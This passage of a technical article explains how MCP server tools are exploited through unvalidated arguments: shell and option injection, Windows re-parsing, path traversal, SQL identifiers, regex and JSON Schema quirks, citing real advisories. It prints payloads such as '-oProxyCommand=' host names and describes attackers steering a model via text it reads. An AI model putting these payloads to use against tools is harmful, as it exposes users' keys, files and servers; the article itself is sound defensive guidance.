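execFile("npm", ["view", packageName], callback);   // does not
```

Snyk also suggests using a library or web interface instead of running a program, where one can do the same job. The package tool, for instance, could query the npm registry directly.

Some jobs do need a shell, usually to connect several programs. In that case the programmer can keep the command text fixed and supply the name through an environment variable:

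```python
import os

subprocess.run(
    'wsctl status "$WS" | tail -n 5',
    shell=True,
    env={**os.environ, "WS": workspace},
)
```

The shell looks for semicolons in step 1 and inserts the variable in step 2, so a semicolon in the name does not end the command. The double quotes prevent steps 3 and 4 from changing the name.

Passing arguments as a list does not prevent shell injection if the program that receives them passes them to another shell. `ssh` does this when it runs a remote command. Given `["ssh", host, "wsctl", "restart", workspace]`, it joins the last three items with spaces and sends the resulting string to a remote shell, which parses it as a command.

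### Values that begin with a hyphen

The list form keeps the name as a single argument, but the program may still treat a name that starts with a hyphen as an option. Option injection means passing a value that starts with a hyphen where the programmer expected a name.

Suppose `wsctl restart --all` restarts every workspace the company hosts. The value `--all` matches `^[a-z0-9-]{1,32}$`, since it contains only hyphens and lowercase letters. If a model writes `--all` as the value of `workspace`, the command restarts every customer's servers, even though no shell is involved. The pattern does reject options such as `--output=file`, because it doesn't allow the equals sign.

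Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control program, had this flaw in its `git_diff` tool, which compares versions of files. The tool takes an argument called `target`, normally the name of a branch or commit. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* prints the function, which placed `target` in Git's argument list without checking it. Git's `--output` option writes the comparison to a file, so a value starting with `--output=` could overwrite any file the server had permission to change. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the repaired version rejects values that start with a hyphen, then uses Git to check that the name refers to something in the repository.

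An unrelated server, `git-mcp-server`, had a shell injection flaw and later an option injection flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) describes the first, in which versions before 2.1.5 built shell commands from unchecked input. In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) reported the second, in version 2.15.1, where three tools did not check names for a leading hyphen. A developer who has removed a shell could easily assume that this prevents both kinds of injection.

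### The SSH server with both faults

`@aiondadotcom/mcp-ssh` lets an assistant run commands and copy files on other machines through SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins. The `hostAlias` argument names the machine. OSV's *GHSA-694p-3fxc-m92h* (2025) recorded a command injection in versions up to 1.0.3. OSV's *GHSA-p4h8-56qp-hpgv* (2026), which GitHub reviewed in April 2026, described two more ways to run commands on the computer running the MCP server.

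One was option injection. The `ssh` option `ProxyCommand` names a local command for making the connection. If `hostAlias` began with `-oProxyCommand=`, `ssh` ran the attacker's command before contacting any other machine. The command could read SSH keys, browser cookies and the credentials of other MCP servers. The attacker only needed the model to read their text at some point in the session. They did not need an account or a network connection to the server, which communicates only with a client on the same computer.

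The other affected Windows. The server passed a list of arguments, but it also set Node's `shell` option to true so that Windows could find `ssh.exe`. This sent the command through `cmd.exe`, the Windows command interpreter, which parsed every argument again. An `&` in `hostAlias`, a file path or several other arguments could therefore start another command.

Version 1.3.5 made four changes:

- It puts the end-of-options marker, `--`, in every call to `ssh` and `scp`, the related program that copies files.
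- It checks `hostAlias` against an allow-list that excludes shell metacharacters and a leading hyphen.
- It accepts only hosts that the user's SSH configuration or list of known hosts already contains.
- On Windows, it starts `ssh.exe` and `scp.exe` by their full paths, without a shell.

The lookup among known hosts would probably have stopped most attacks by itself, because an ordinary host list has no entry beginning with `-oProxyCommand=`.

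### Where the end-of-options marker fails

By convention, a program treats everything after `--` as data, even if it begins with a hyphen:

```python
subprocess.run(["wsctl", "restart", "--", workspace])
```

OSV recommends using the `--` marker with `execFile`, while the corrected code in Snyk's guide leaves it out. But the marker only works if the program being called implements it, and some programs don't. For example, `find` treats an argument with a leading hyphen as part of its search expression, even after `--`.

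Some Git commands, including `git diff` and `git checkout`, use `--` differently, to separate the names of branches and commits from the names of files. A developer who changes `git diff main` to `git diff -- main` will compare a file called `main` instead of the branch, and the output will usually be empty. Git provides `--end-of-options` to mark where options end, but old versions lack it.

GCVE's catalogue page *CWE-88* lists 758 argument injection vulnerabilities, including one in the JavaScript package manager pnpm. pnpm reads a commit identifier from a project file and passes it to both `git fetch` and `git checkout`. The advisory recommends adding `--` before such values and accepting only 40 hexadecimal digits. In `git checkout`, however, `--` would make Git look for a file with the commit's name. The digit check works for both commands, but it rejects commits from repositories that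 use Git's newer 64-digit identifiers.

If a program accepts named options, the caller can also pass a value that starts with a hyphen as part of one. Most parsers read everything after the equals sign in `--workspace=--all` as the value. File tools can put `./` before a relative path, so that `-notes.txt` becomes `./-notes.txt`.

The hosting company has an easier option because it controls workspace names. It can require names to start with a letter or digit, using the pattern `^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}$`. This rule protects every program that receives the name, even if the program doesn't support a marker.

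### Windows parses arguments again

Linux gives a new program a list of arguments, but Windows gives it a single string. When a Python or Node program supplies a list, the library joins the items into one string, adding quotation marks and backslashes where needed, and the receiving program splits it again. This usually works because most Windows programs use the same splitting rules.

On Windows, `cmd.exe` expands a variable written between percent signs even inside double quotes, and it does not treat single quotes as quotation marks. Armor1's *How to Check Your MCP Server for CVE-2026-5603's Vulnerability Pattern* describes a server for the Magento shop software in which 16 tools put single quotes around their arguments. The quotes worked on Linux, but on Windows an `&` inside them still separated two commands, so a developer who tested only on Linux would have missed the flaw.

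Windows runs batch files (`.bat` or `.cmd`) through `cmd.exe` even if the calling program did not ask for a shell, so removing `shell=True` does not always avoid `cmd.exe`. On Windows, `npm` is a batch file, so Snyk's corrected call to `execFile("npm", ...)` does not work as written. Since 2024, Node has refused to start a batch file unless the `shell` option is on. A developer who turns it on to get rid of the error makes injection possible again.

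It is safer to start an `.exe` file by its full path, as the repaired SSH server does. If only a batch file is available, the validator must restrict the name to characters that `cmd.exe` does not interpret, such as letters, digits and hyphens. Even then, the program that the batch file runs can treat a name that starts with a hyphen as an option.

### Why lists of forbidden characters fail

A validator can use an allow-list of what it permits or a block-list of what it forbids. Adding a block-list of shell metacharacters to a tool that already builds command strings is harder than it looks, because the programmer must know the syntax of every component the value will reach.

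The server `mcp-shell` ran only programs on an approved list, which included Git by default, and rejected common shell metacharacters. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sonirico/Mcp-Shell package* (2026), it did not reject a character that Git uses in its settings to mark a shell command. A caller could therefore run any command through Git without using a forbidden character, because the programmer had not considered how Git would interpret the text.

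Converting text after the check causes similar gaps. A fullwidth semicolon passes a list that forbids only the ordinary semicolon, and NFKC normalization then converts it to the ordinary one. A list of forbidden characters also can't handle characters that are dangerous only in certain positions. For example, the hyphen is harmless in `acme-prod` but not in `-acme`.

Lists of forbidden words can miss queries they are meant to block and reject harmless ones. A pattern in Snyk's guide blocks PostgreSQL's system functions by looking for `pg_`, the rest of the name and an opening parenthesis. The pattern doesn't allow for a space before the parenthesis, which SQL permits, so adding one gets a query past it. The guide's list also forbids the word `copy`, so it would reject a harmless query on a column with that name.

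*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* gives an example with URLs. After Snyk reported that the web-page converter `markdownify-mcp` would fetch internal addresses, a contributor limited it to web URLs and blocked private IP addresses. A user then pointed out that the new check could be bypassed in all the ways already known to work against the code it was based on.

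Mistakes in an allow-list are also easier to find. If the list omits a character that people need, the validator refuses a legitimate value (a false reject) and a user complains. A gap in a block-list lets a harmful value through without any error (a false accept), and an attacker may be the first to notice it.

### Paths

In a path, a slash separates folders and `..` means the folder above. If a file tool appends the name it receives to `/srv/workspaces/`, the name `../../etc/passwd` leads up two levels and then down to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts.

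The `workspace` pattern excludes dots and slashes, so on Linux this attack fails. On Windows, the names `nul` and `con` satisfy the pattern but belong to devices, so a tool that uses workspace names as folder names has to refuse them separately. A tool that opens users' files needs to accept folders and dots, and must work out where a path really leads before deciding whether to allow it:

```python
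from pathlib import Path

BASE = Path("/srv/workspaces").resolve()

def safe_path(name):
    path = (BASE / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(BASE):
        raise ValueError("path is outside the workspace folder")
    return path
```

`resolve` removes the dot segments and follows symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. `is_relative_to` then compares whole folder names. These inputs make good tests:

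| Name | Resolved path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `acme-prod/notes.txt` | `/srv/workspaces/acme-prod/notes.txt` | Accepted |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refused |
| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refused |
| `../workspaces-old/a.txt` | `/srv/workspaces-old/a.txt` | Refused |
| `acme-prod/../other-prod/a.txt` | `/srv/workspaces/other-prod/a.txt` | Accepted |

In the third row, the name begins with a slash, so Python discards the base folder and uses the name alone. The fourth row would pass a simple check that the path starts with `/srv/workspaces`, because `/srv/workspaces-old` starts with the same characters. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Ssh-Tool package* (2026) lists mistakes of this kind, along with incomplete path resolution, among the flaws fixed in version 2.1.1 of another SSH server. The path in the last row leads to another customer's files, so `BASE` should be the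 folder of the workspace the caller is allowed to use, not the folder that holds all the workspaces.

Snyk's guide has a similar function for Node, which correctly adds a slash to the base folder before comparing. But the function uses `path.resolve`, which doesn't follow symbolic links. If the folder contains a link to `/etc`, a path through that link passes the check. Node's `fs.realpathSync` follows links, but only works on paths that exist. A tool creating a file can apply it to the parent folder instead.

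Links have caused vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, did not check for them when it wrote workspace files, so an attacker could write anywhere on the developer's system. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* lists a link bypass and a separate folder-containment bypass in Anthropic's MCP server for files. Even a correct check can go out of date if an attacker can replace a folder with a link before the tool opens the file. Running the tool under an account that can read only the permitted folders limits the damage.

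Checking that a file exists does not replace checking its location. Snyk found that `markdownify-mcp` checked only that a file existed before returning its contents, so it would return any file the server could read. Looking up a value in a list works for Git branches and SSH hosts because the list contains only permitted values, but a disk also contains files the tool should not access.

When a path fails validation, the operation also has to stop. Snyk's guide describes a documentation server for the Mastra framework whose path check detected a path leading outside the permitted folder, logged the attempt and returned "not found". The calling code treated this as a mistyped name and searched for similar folders using the same path, without validating it. The resulting suggestions revealed the contents of folders outside the permitted one. If the check had raised an error, as `safe_path`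 does, the search would not have run.

Anthropic's Git server let an administrator name a permitted repository at startup, but Cyata found that the server never compared this setting with the path in a tool call, so the model could access every repository on the machine. The model could also use another tool to turn an ordinary folder into a repository and then read its files through Git. Anthropic initially classed Cyata's report as merely informative, and fixed the flaws in December 2025 after a second report showed that an attacker could delete files and run code.

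### Table and column names in SQL

Database libraries can keep a value separate from the SQL statement by sending it as a parameter:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM usage WHERE workspace = ?", (workspace,))
```

The database substitutes the value for the question mark after it has parsed the statement, so quotation marks and semicolons in `workspace` have no effect on the syntax. This method does not work for table or column names, because the database needs those in order to parse the statement. In SQLite, a small database that comes with Python, the attempt sometimes fails without an error:

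| Statement | Parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM ?` | `usage` | Syntax error |
| `SELECT ? FROM usage` | `region` | The word "region" once for every row |
| `SELECT * FROM usage ORDER BY ?` | `region` | The rows, not sorted by region |

A programmer who sees these results may go back to building the string. Suppose a reporting tool takes a table name, checks it against the `workspace` pattern and inserts it here:

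```python
sql = f"SELECT * FROM {table} WHERE public = 1"
```

The value `usage--` satisfies the pattern. Two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the condition that excludes private rows, and returns those rows too. A pattern that is safe for a shell argument may therefore not be safe for SQL.

Database libraries often have a function that quotes a name correctly, which would make the database look for a table called `usage--` and report an error. But quoting doesn't limit the caller's choice, and `api_keys` is a perfectly valid table name. A lookup table solves both problems:

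```python
TABLES = {"usage": "usage_daily", "errors": "error_log"}

def public_rows(name):
    table = TABLES[name]     # any other name raises KeyError
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {table} WHERE public = 1")
```

The model's text only selects an entry, and the programmer supplies the text that enters the SQL. The same method works for columns and for the sort directions `ASC` and `DESC`.

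Snyk's guide includes a tool that describes a table's columns. The tool checks the table's name against an allow-list, then sends the name as a parameter. This is possible because the tool searches the database's own catalogue, where table names are stored as ordinary values. Snyk also recommends giving the server a database account that can read only certain tables, which would protect `api_keys` even if someone later added it to the lookup table by mistake.

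### A census of 53 vulnerabilities

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, by researchers at Tongji University, counts how often each kind of flaw appears in public reports about MCP servers. It then proposes SpellSmith, a defence that adds warnings to tool descriptions.

They first searched the US National Vulnerability Database for the keyword "MCP" as of February 2026. Of the 116 entries returned, two of the researchers judged that 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers. The team also searched 100 MCP projects on GitHub, chosen from the most-starred results, for security reports. The 25 formal advisories overlapped with the database records, but 147 public issues yielded 18 more vulnerabilities. The total was 53, in 45 servers:

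| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Path traversal, leading outside a permitted folder | 9 |
| Unauthorized access | 6 |
| DNS rebinding, in which a web page reaches a private server through a changing domain name | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery, in which the server fetches an attacker's choice of URL | 3 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL injection | 2 |

The paper classes 43 of the 53 flaws as taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation such as a shell or a database query. They cover every type in the table except unauthorized access and DNS rebinding. An attacker triggers 40 of the 53 when a tool runs and the other 13 when a server registers its tools with the client, so at least three of the taint-style flaws are triggered at registration. A forged call can also trigger the 40 runtime flaws, so that figure is not a count of model mistakes.

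The census covers reported flaws in open-source projects and leaves out companies' private servers, so it can't show what share of all MCP servers are vulnerable. The GitHub sample favours popular projects and leaves out those that generate their tools while running. The counts also depend on what security researchers look for, and a call to `exec` is easy to find by searching the code. One researcher, Liran Tal, disclosed both the simulator flaw and the port-number flaw, in nearly identical advisories.

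The census has no separate category for option injection, so the paper doesn't show how common it is. Its data also end before the SSH server's advisory in April 2026 and the `git-mcp-server` report in September.

The researchers also examined 41 repairs. In 19, developers replaced the dangerous code with a safer implementation, and in 17 they sanitized the input. In the rest, they removed the feature or isolated the server. Four of the vulnerabilities were still exploitable after repair. The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code, though a few large rewrites could account for much of that. Replacing one `exec` call with `execFile` changes far fewer lines.

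## Patterns and schemas that accept more than they seem to

With the rule against leading hyphens, the `workspace` pattern is `^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}$`. It appears to permit only letters, digits and hyphens, but in Python it also lets a newline through:

```python
import re

PATTERN = r"^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}$"
bool(re.search(PATTERN, "acme-prod\n"))   # True
```

In Python's regular expressions, a dollar sign matches at the end of the string and also just before a newline at the end, according to the *re* documentation. The rule comes from Perl, where it is convenient because programs often read files one line at a time with the newline still attached. But a validator that uses a dollar sign to mark the end of a name also accepts a name followed by a newline, which can split a log entry or a command.

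### One pattern in six languages

The original pattern, `^[a-z0-9-]{1,32}$`, has the same problem. This table shows which values it accepts when a program uses the language's ordinary search function:

| Value | Python `search` | JavaScript `test` | Java `find` | Ruby `match?` | Go `MatchString` | Rust `is_match` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `acme-prod` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `acme-prod; id` | No | No | No | No | No | No |
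| `acme-prod` and a newline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `acme-prod` and a carriage return | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| `acme-prod`, a newline and `id` | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

In JavaScript, Go and Rust, the dollar sign behaves as most programmers expect. According to MDN's JavaScript reference *Input boundary assertion*, it matches only at the end of the input unless the programmer sets the `m` flag. Go's syntax notes (2012) define it as the end of the text, and *Crate regex* on Docs.rs, the manual for Rust's usual regular expression library, uses `^` and `$` to check a whole string.

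At the end of a string, Java's dollar sign matches before more kinds of line terminator than Python's does. A manual from MPI, a language research institute, reproduces Java's list, which includes the carriage return, U+0085, U+2028 and U+2029. For years, Java's documentation wrongly promised a match only at the very end of the string, so a programmer reported as a bug, in OpenJDK's *JDK 8251864*, that `^(\d+)$` accepted digits followed by a newline. The Java developers kept the behaviour and corrected the documentation, as OpenJDK's *Document the default behavior of '$' in regular expressions correctly* records.

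Ruby is the most dangerous of the six for this pattern. Its `^` and `$` always match at the start and end of a line, so one valid line gets the whole string accepted, whatever the other lines contain and however long they are. The code scanner CodeQL has a rule for this mistake, *Badly anchored regular expression*, with a security severity of 7.8 out of 10. Regular-Expressions.info's *Quick Start* lists C++'s `std::regex` as behaving the same way.

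Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and Rust also match line by line if the programmer turns on multi-line mode. Ruby's `m` option only lets a dot match a newline, so turning it off does not change the anchors.

### Searching and full matching

If a pattern has no anchors, most of these functions look for it anywhere in the string. Go (2009), for example, documents `MatchString` as reporting whether a string contains any match. The pattern `[a-z0-9-]{1,32}` therefore accepts `acme-prod; id`, because `acme-prod` matches. The length limit also fails, since a string of a thousand lowercase letters contains a run of 32.

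Python has three functions that differ on this point. With the unanchored pattern, they give these results:

| Function | `acme-prod; id` | `; acme-prod` | `acme-prod` and a newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| `re.search` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `re.match` | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| `re.fullmatch` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

`re.match` is easy to misread because it anchors the match only at the start of the string. `re.fullmatch` requires the entire string to match, so it rejects a trailing newline even if the pattern ends in `$`. Java's `matches` method works like `re.fullmatch`, and its `find` method works like `re.search`.

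Anchors can also fail when a pattern lists alternatives. In `^acme-prod|acme-test$`, the caret applies only to the first name and the dollar sign only to the second. A search with this pattern accepts `acme-prod; id` because it starts with the first name. Adding parentheses, as in `^(acme-prod|acme-test)$`, applies both anchors to both names.

These checks apply the intended rule in each language:

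| Language | Check |
|---|---|
| Python | `re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}", name)` |
| JavaScript | `/^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}$/.test(name)` |
| Java | `name.matches("[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}")` |
| Ruby | `name.match?(/\A[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}\z/)` |
| Go | `regexp.MustCompile("^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}$").MatchString(name)` |
| Rust | `Regex::new("^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}$").unwrap().is_match(name)` |

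The JavaScript check needs a type check before it, such as `typeof name === "string"`. The `test` method converts its argument to a string, so if the model leaves out `workspace`, `undefined` becomes the string "undefined", which the pattern accepts.

In Ruby, `\A` and `\z` match the start and end of the whole string. The capital `\Z` has different meanings in different languages, so programmers need to check it when they copy a pattern from one to another. In Python, it matches only at the very end. In Ruby, according to *class Regexp*, it also matches before a final newline, and a copy of Java's source code at yawk.at defines Java's `\Z` in much the same way. Python 3.14 added `\z` with the same meaning as its `\Z`, but code that must run on older versions can't use `\z`.

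JavaScript is getting these anchors too. TC39's *Regular Expression Buffer Boundaries for ECMAScript* (2026), a draft from the committee that maintains the language, had reached the third of the committee's main stages by July. MDN's *Buffer boundary assertion* recommends staying with `^` and `$` for simple checks because more browsers support them. The new anchors work only in Unicode-aware mode. Without the flag for that mode, JavaScript reads `\A` and `\z` as the letters A and z, so the Ruby pattern would reject `acme-prod` and accept `Aacme-prodz`.

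### What the brackets let in

A hyphen between two characters in square brackets usually stands for a range. If a programmer writes `[a-z0-9.-_]` to allow dots, hyphens and underscores, `.-_` matches every ASCII character from the dot to the underscore, including the slash, the semicolon, the angle brackets and the backslash. It does not match the hyphen, so the mistake will probably be noticed when a user's hyphenated name is rejected. The mistake in `[A-z]` is harder to notice. This range accepts all the letters, plus the six characters between Z and a: `[`, `\`, `]`, `^`, `_` and the backtick.

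The shorthands `\d` for digits and `\w` for word characters depend on the language:

| Language | `\d` | `\w` |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Rust | Decimal digits of every script | Letters and digits of every script, and some other characters |
| JavaScript, Java, Ruby, Go | `0` to `9` | ASCII letters, digits and the underscore |

In an example from the Rust manual, the pattern `^\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}$` accepts 𝟚𝟘𝟙𝟘-𝟘𝟛-𝟙𝟜, a date written in outlined mathematical digits. In a tool argument, such a value could pass the validator and become an ordinary date when a later component applies NFKC.

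Neither Rust's nor Python's `\w` is a good rule for names in many scripts. Rust's matches around 140,000 code points, according to Docs.rs. These include combining marks, such as variation selectors, so `^[\w-]{1,32}$` accepts `acme-prod` with an invisible variation selector at the end. With Python's `\w`, which excludes combining marks, the same pattern rejects that name but also rejects many ordinary Hindi words, because their vowel signs are combining marks.

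Python's `re.ASCII` flag restricts `\w` and `\d` to ASCII. In Rust, `(?-u:\w)` and `(?-u:\d)` do the same. Writing out `[a-z0-9]` is simpler, and it means the same thing in all six languages as long as matching is case-sensitive.

Case-insensitive matching can add characters from outside ASCII to `[a-z]`. The Kelvin sign, K (U+212A), has the ordinary k as its lowercase form, and the long s, ſ (U+017F), has S as its capital. An engine that compares letters by Unicode's case rules therefore accepts both:

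| Option | What `[a-z]` accepts besides ASCII letters |
|---|---|
| Python, `re.IGNORECASE` | K, ſ, İ (U+0130) and ı (U+0131) |
| JavaScript, `i` | Nothing |
| JavaScript, `i` and `u` | K and ſ |
| Java, `CASE_INSENSITIVE` | Nothing |
| Go, `(?i)` | K and ſ |
| Rust, `(?i)` | K and ſ |

The two JavaScript rows come from MDN's *RegExp.prototype.ignoreCase*. A programmer who adds `u` to support emoji elsewhere in a pattern can therefore accidentally admit two new letters. Java accepts the same four extra letters as Python if the programmer adds `UNICODE_CASE`. Ruby programmers should expect at least the Kelvin sign and the long s. In Rust, case-insensitive mode extends every character class in the pattern, according to the notes in Android's copy of the library.

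Suppose the hosting company adds `re.IGNORECASE` to its check so that it accepts `Acme-Prod`. The name `acme-bacKup`, with a Kelvin sign in place of the k, now passes too. If the next line of code is `name.lower()`, the Kelvin sign becomes an ordinary k, and the tool restarts `acme-backup`. A block-list that ran before that line would have missed the name. The company can avoid this by leaving the flag off and writing `[A-Za-z0-9-]`.

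### What a schema checks

MCP servers write their tools' input schemas in JSON Schema, a standard for stating what a piece of JSON may contain. Model Context Protocol makes the 2020-12 version of that standard the default. A schema for the running example could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "workspace": {
      "type": "string",
      "maxLength": 32,
      "pattern": "^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}$"
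    }
  },
  "required": ["workspace"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keywords have narrower meanings than their names suggest:

- `type` restricts the kind of value. Without it, the schema accepts `42` or a list, because `pattern` and `maxLength` apply only to strings and have no effect on anything else.
- `maxLength` counts code points, not bytes or UTF-16 units.
- `pattern` searches. JSON Schema does not anchor it, so `[a-z0-9-]+` accepts any string with one permitted character in it.
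- `enum` lists the permitted values. It compares them exactly and does not involve a regular expression.
- `required` makes the argument compulsory, and `additionalProperties` set to false refuses arguments the schema does not name. Both are optional, and a schema without them accepts a call with no workspace or with an unexpected `force`.

JSON Schema validators are supposed to ignore keywords they don't recognize, so a misspelled keyword usually causes no error. For example, `"maxlength": 32` imposes no limit because the correct keyword is `maxLength`. In the 2020-12 version, `format` is only an annotation by default, and many libraries accept any string under `"format": "uuid"` until the programmer turns on format checking.

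For a short, fixed set of values, such as three server regions, `enum` is the best choice because there is no pattern to get wrong. It works less well for workspaces, because customers create new ones all the time and a list shared by all callers would reveal each customer's workspace names to the others.

JSON Schema recommends JavaScript's dialect for `pattern`, but many libraries use whatever engine their own language has. The same schema then gives different results:

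| Library | Engine | `acme-prod` and a newline |
|---|---|---|
| Ajv, for JavaScript | JavaScript, with the `u` flag | Refused |
| `jsonschema`, for Python | Python's `re.search` | Accepted |
| Pydantic, for Python | Rust's, by default | Refused |

Two servers built on the same MCP library can therefore accept different strings for the same pattern. In version 1 of the official Python library, the low-level interface checks arguments with `jsonschema`, and the high-level one, FastMCP, uses Pydantic. A tool moved from FastMCP to the low-level interface with its pattern unchanged starts accepting newlines. Pydantic also has a setting that switches it to Python's regex engine, which programmers use when they need features that Rust's lacks.

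This is hard to fix inside the schema. `\z` is too new in both Python and JavaScript, and `\Z` means different things in different regex engines. A lookahead, which checks the next character without consuming it, can rule out the newline in Python, but Go and Rust do not support lookaheads. The company should keep the ordinary pattern in the schema, where models and clients can see what a name looks like, and run the full match from the earlier table in the tool's own code.

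### When two parsers read the same JSON differently

A schema validator works on the object that a parser has already built, so it can't detect anything the parser dropped. Consider these arguments:

```json
{ "workspace": "acme-test", "workspace": "acme-prod" }
```

The JSON standard recommends unique keys but does not require them, and it leaves the handling of duplicates to the parser. Python and JavaScript keep the last value, while the usual lookup function in cJSON, a small C library, returns the first. If a restart request contains the same key twice, first with the value `acme-test` and then with `acme-prod`, a gateway that uses cJSON would check `acme-test`, which its rules permit, and pass the text on to a Python server that restarts `acme-prod`.

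Parsers also differ on damaged escapes. JSON escapes a character above U+FFFF as a surrogate pair, which is two escapes in a row, and one half alone does not represent a character.

| Parser | Duplicate key | Half a surrogate pair, such as `\ud800` |
|---|---|---|
| Python `json` | Keeps the last | Keeps it in the string |
| JavaScript `JSON.parse` | Keeps the last | Keeps it in the string |
| Go `encoding/json` | Keeps the last | Replaces it with U+FFFD |
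| Rust `serde_json` | Error for a fixed structure, otherwise keeps the last | Error |

In Go, `acme\ud800` and `acme\ud801` become the same name. In Python they remain different, and either one causes an error later when the program encodes it as UTF-8. The `workspace` pattern rejects both, whichever parser produced them.

Go's original `encoding/json` package also ignores case when it matches keys to the fields of a struct, and it uses Unicode's rules for this. The key `workſpace`, with a long s, therefore sets the `workspace` field, but a gateway that looks up `workspace` by its exact spelling misses it and doesn't check the value. The newer version of the package matches case exactly and rejects duplicate keys by default.

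A search of the raw text can miss even a correct key, because JSON allows escapes in keys as well as values. For example, `"work\u0073pace"` becomes `"workspace"` after parsing. A gateway that needs to inspect an argument should parse the request, reject duplicate keys, and forward new JSON generated from the parsed object, so that the server receives only what the gateway checked.

Python can refuse duplicates with a short function:

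```python
import json

def unique_keys(pairs):
    result = dict(pairs)
    if len(result) != len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("duplicate key")
    return result

arguments = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=unique_keys)
```

These disagreements don't affect a server that parses the request once, validates the resulting object and passes that same object to the tool. They matter when a proxy, a logger or a second service reads the original text separately.

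### Masking tokens while the model writes

Constrained decoding, the general name for Anthropic's grammar-constrained sampling, applies a schema earlier, while the model is still writing. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software does some extra work first:

1. It converts the schema into a grammar before the model starts.
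2. It keeps track of how far the output has got in that grammar.
3. It finds the tokens that could come next without breaking the grammar.
4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is known as masking.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and picks a token.

Suppose the model has written `acme` as the value of `workspace` and assigns these probabilities to the next token:

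| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `_prod` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `-prod` | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Closing quotation mark | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tokens containing other forbidden characters | 0.02 | 0 |

The pattern forbids the underscore, so the model can't write `acme_prod`. Three times in four it writes `acme-prod`, which is probably what the user wanted, but otherwise it stops at `acme`, which may be a different customer's workspace.

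Because of the mask, the server receives a well-formed name and can't detect the mistake. Without the mask, it would have refused `acme_prod` and returned an error that the model could act on. An `enum` can make this worse, because the model has to output one of the listed workspaces even when asked about one that is missing. A developer can reduce the risk by letting the model answer in text instead of forcing a tool call, so that it can ask which workspace the user means.

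### Which constraints the providers enforce

Providers support only part of JSON Schema in constrained decoding. In late 2025, their documentation gave this picture for strings:

| Provider and mode | `enum` | `pattern` | `maxLength` | Result of an unsupported keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, strict | Supported | Supported | Not listed | Error |
| Anthropic, strict | Supported | Simple expressions only | Not supported | Error |
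| Google Gemini, structured output | Supported | Not listed | Not listed | Ignored |

Returning an error for an unsupported pattern is much better than silently ignoring it. A developer who sends Gemini a schema with such a pattern gets normal-looking output and may conclude that the pattern is enforced. Anthropic's client libraries could hide the problem differently. For some requests, they removed an unsupported keyword from the schema, put the rule into the description for the model to read, and checked the finished response themselves. That check runs on the client, so it doesn't protect a server that receives calls from other clients.

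Because `maxLength` is the least dependable of the three keywords, the pattern should also include the length limit, written as `{0,31}`. Anthropic's guide warned that repetition counts with large ranges may not work, so a limit of several thousand characters may have to stay in the server's code.

Whether a provider enforces a schema depends on the mode as much as the keyword. OpenAI and Anthropic guaranteed a match with the schema only for tools marked as strict. Google guaranteed one for function calls in its ANY and VALIDATED modes, but not in the default mode. These details change often, so a developer can test the current behaviour by asking the model several times, in plain words, to send a workspace name with a semicolon in it. A semicolon in any of the results proves that the provider does not enforce the pattern, but a lack of semicolons is weaker evidence that it does, because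 the model may have left it out anyway.

An MCP server publishes one schema, and each client chooses which model to use, whether to turn on strict mode, and which keywords to remove so the provider accepts the schema. The server's author usually doesn't know what the client chose for a given call, and forged calls skip the provider, so the server has to apply the complete rule to every call.

### The names of the tools themselves

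Tool names are identifiers too, and the rules for them show how a stated limit can differ from the one that software applies. The Model Context Protocol's rules began with a proposal called SEP-986, which, as accepted, allowed names of 1 to 64 characters drawn from ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and forward slashes. The current specification allows 1 to 128 characters but no longer allows the slash, so `user-profile/update`, one of the proposal's examples of a valid name, now breaks the rule.

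The current rule is only a recommendation (the specification uses SHOULD), so a server can give a tool a name in Cyrillic or with a space and still comply. Libraries differ in how they treat such names.

The official Python library logs a warning about an invalid tool name but still registers the tool. In Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, one function marks a name as invalid if it is empty, too long or contains a forbidden character, and another logs the problems with a notice that registration will proceed. A leading hyphen, as in `--all`, produces a warning but does not make the name invalid. The first log line includes the name unescaped, so a newline in the name splits the warning across two lines.

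ExMCP, an Elixir library, returns an error instead. Its documentation makes the recommendation a requirement and gives the pattern as `^[a-zA-Z0-9_.\-]+$`. Elixir's regular expressions follow Perl's rule for the dollar sign, so that pattern by itself accepts `my_tool` followed by a newline. The Python library calls `match`, so it would also accept the newline if its pattern ended in a dollar sign.

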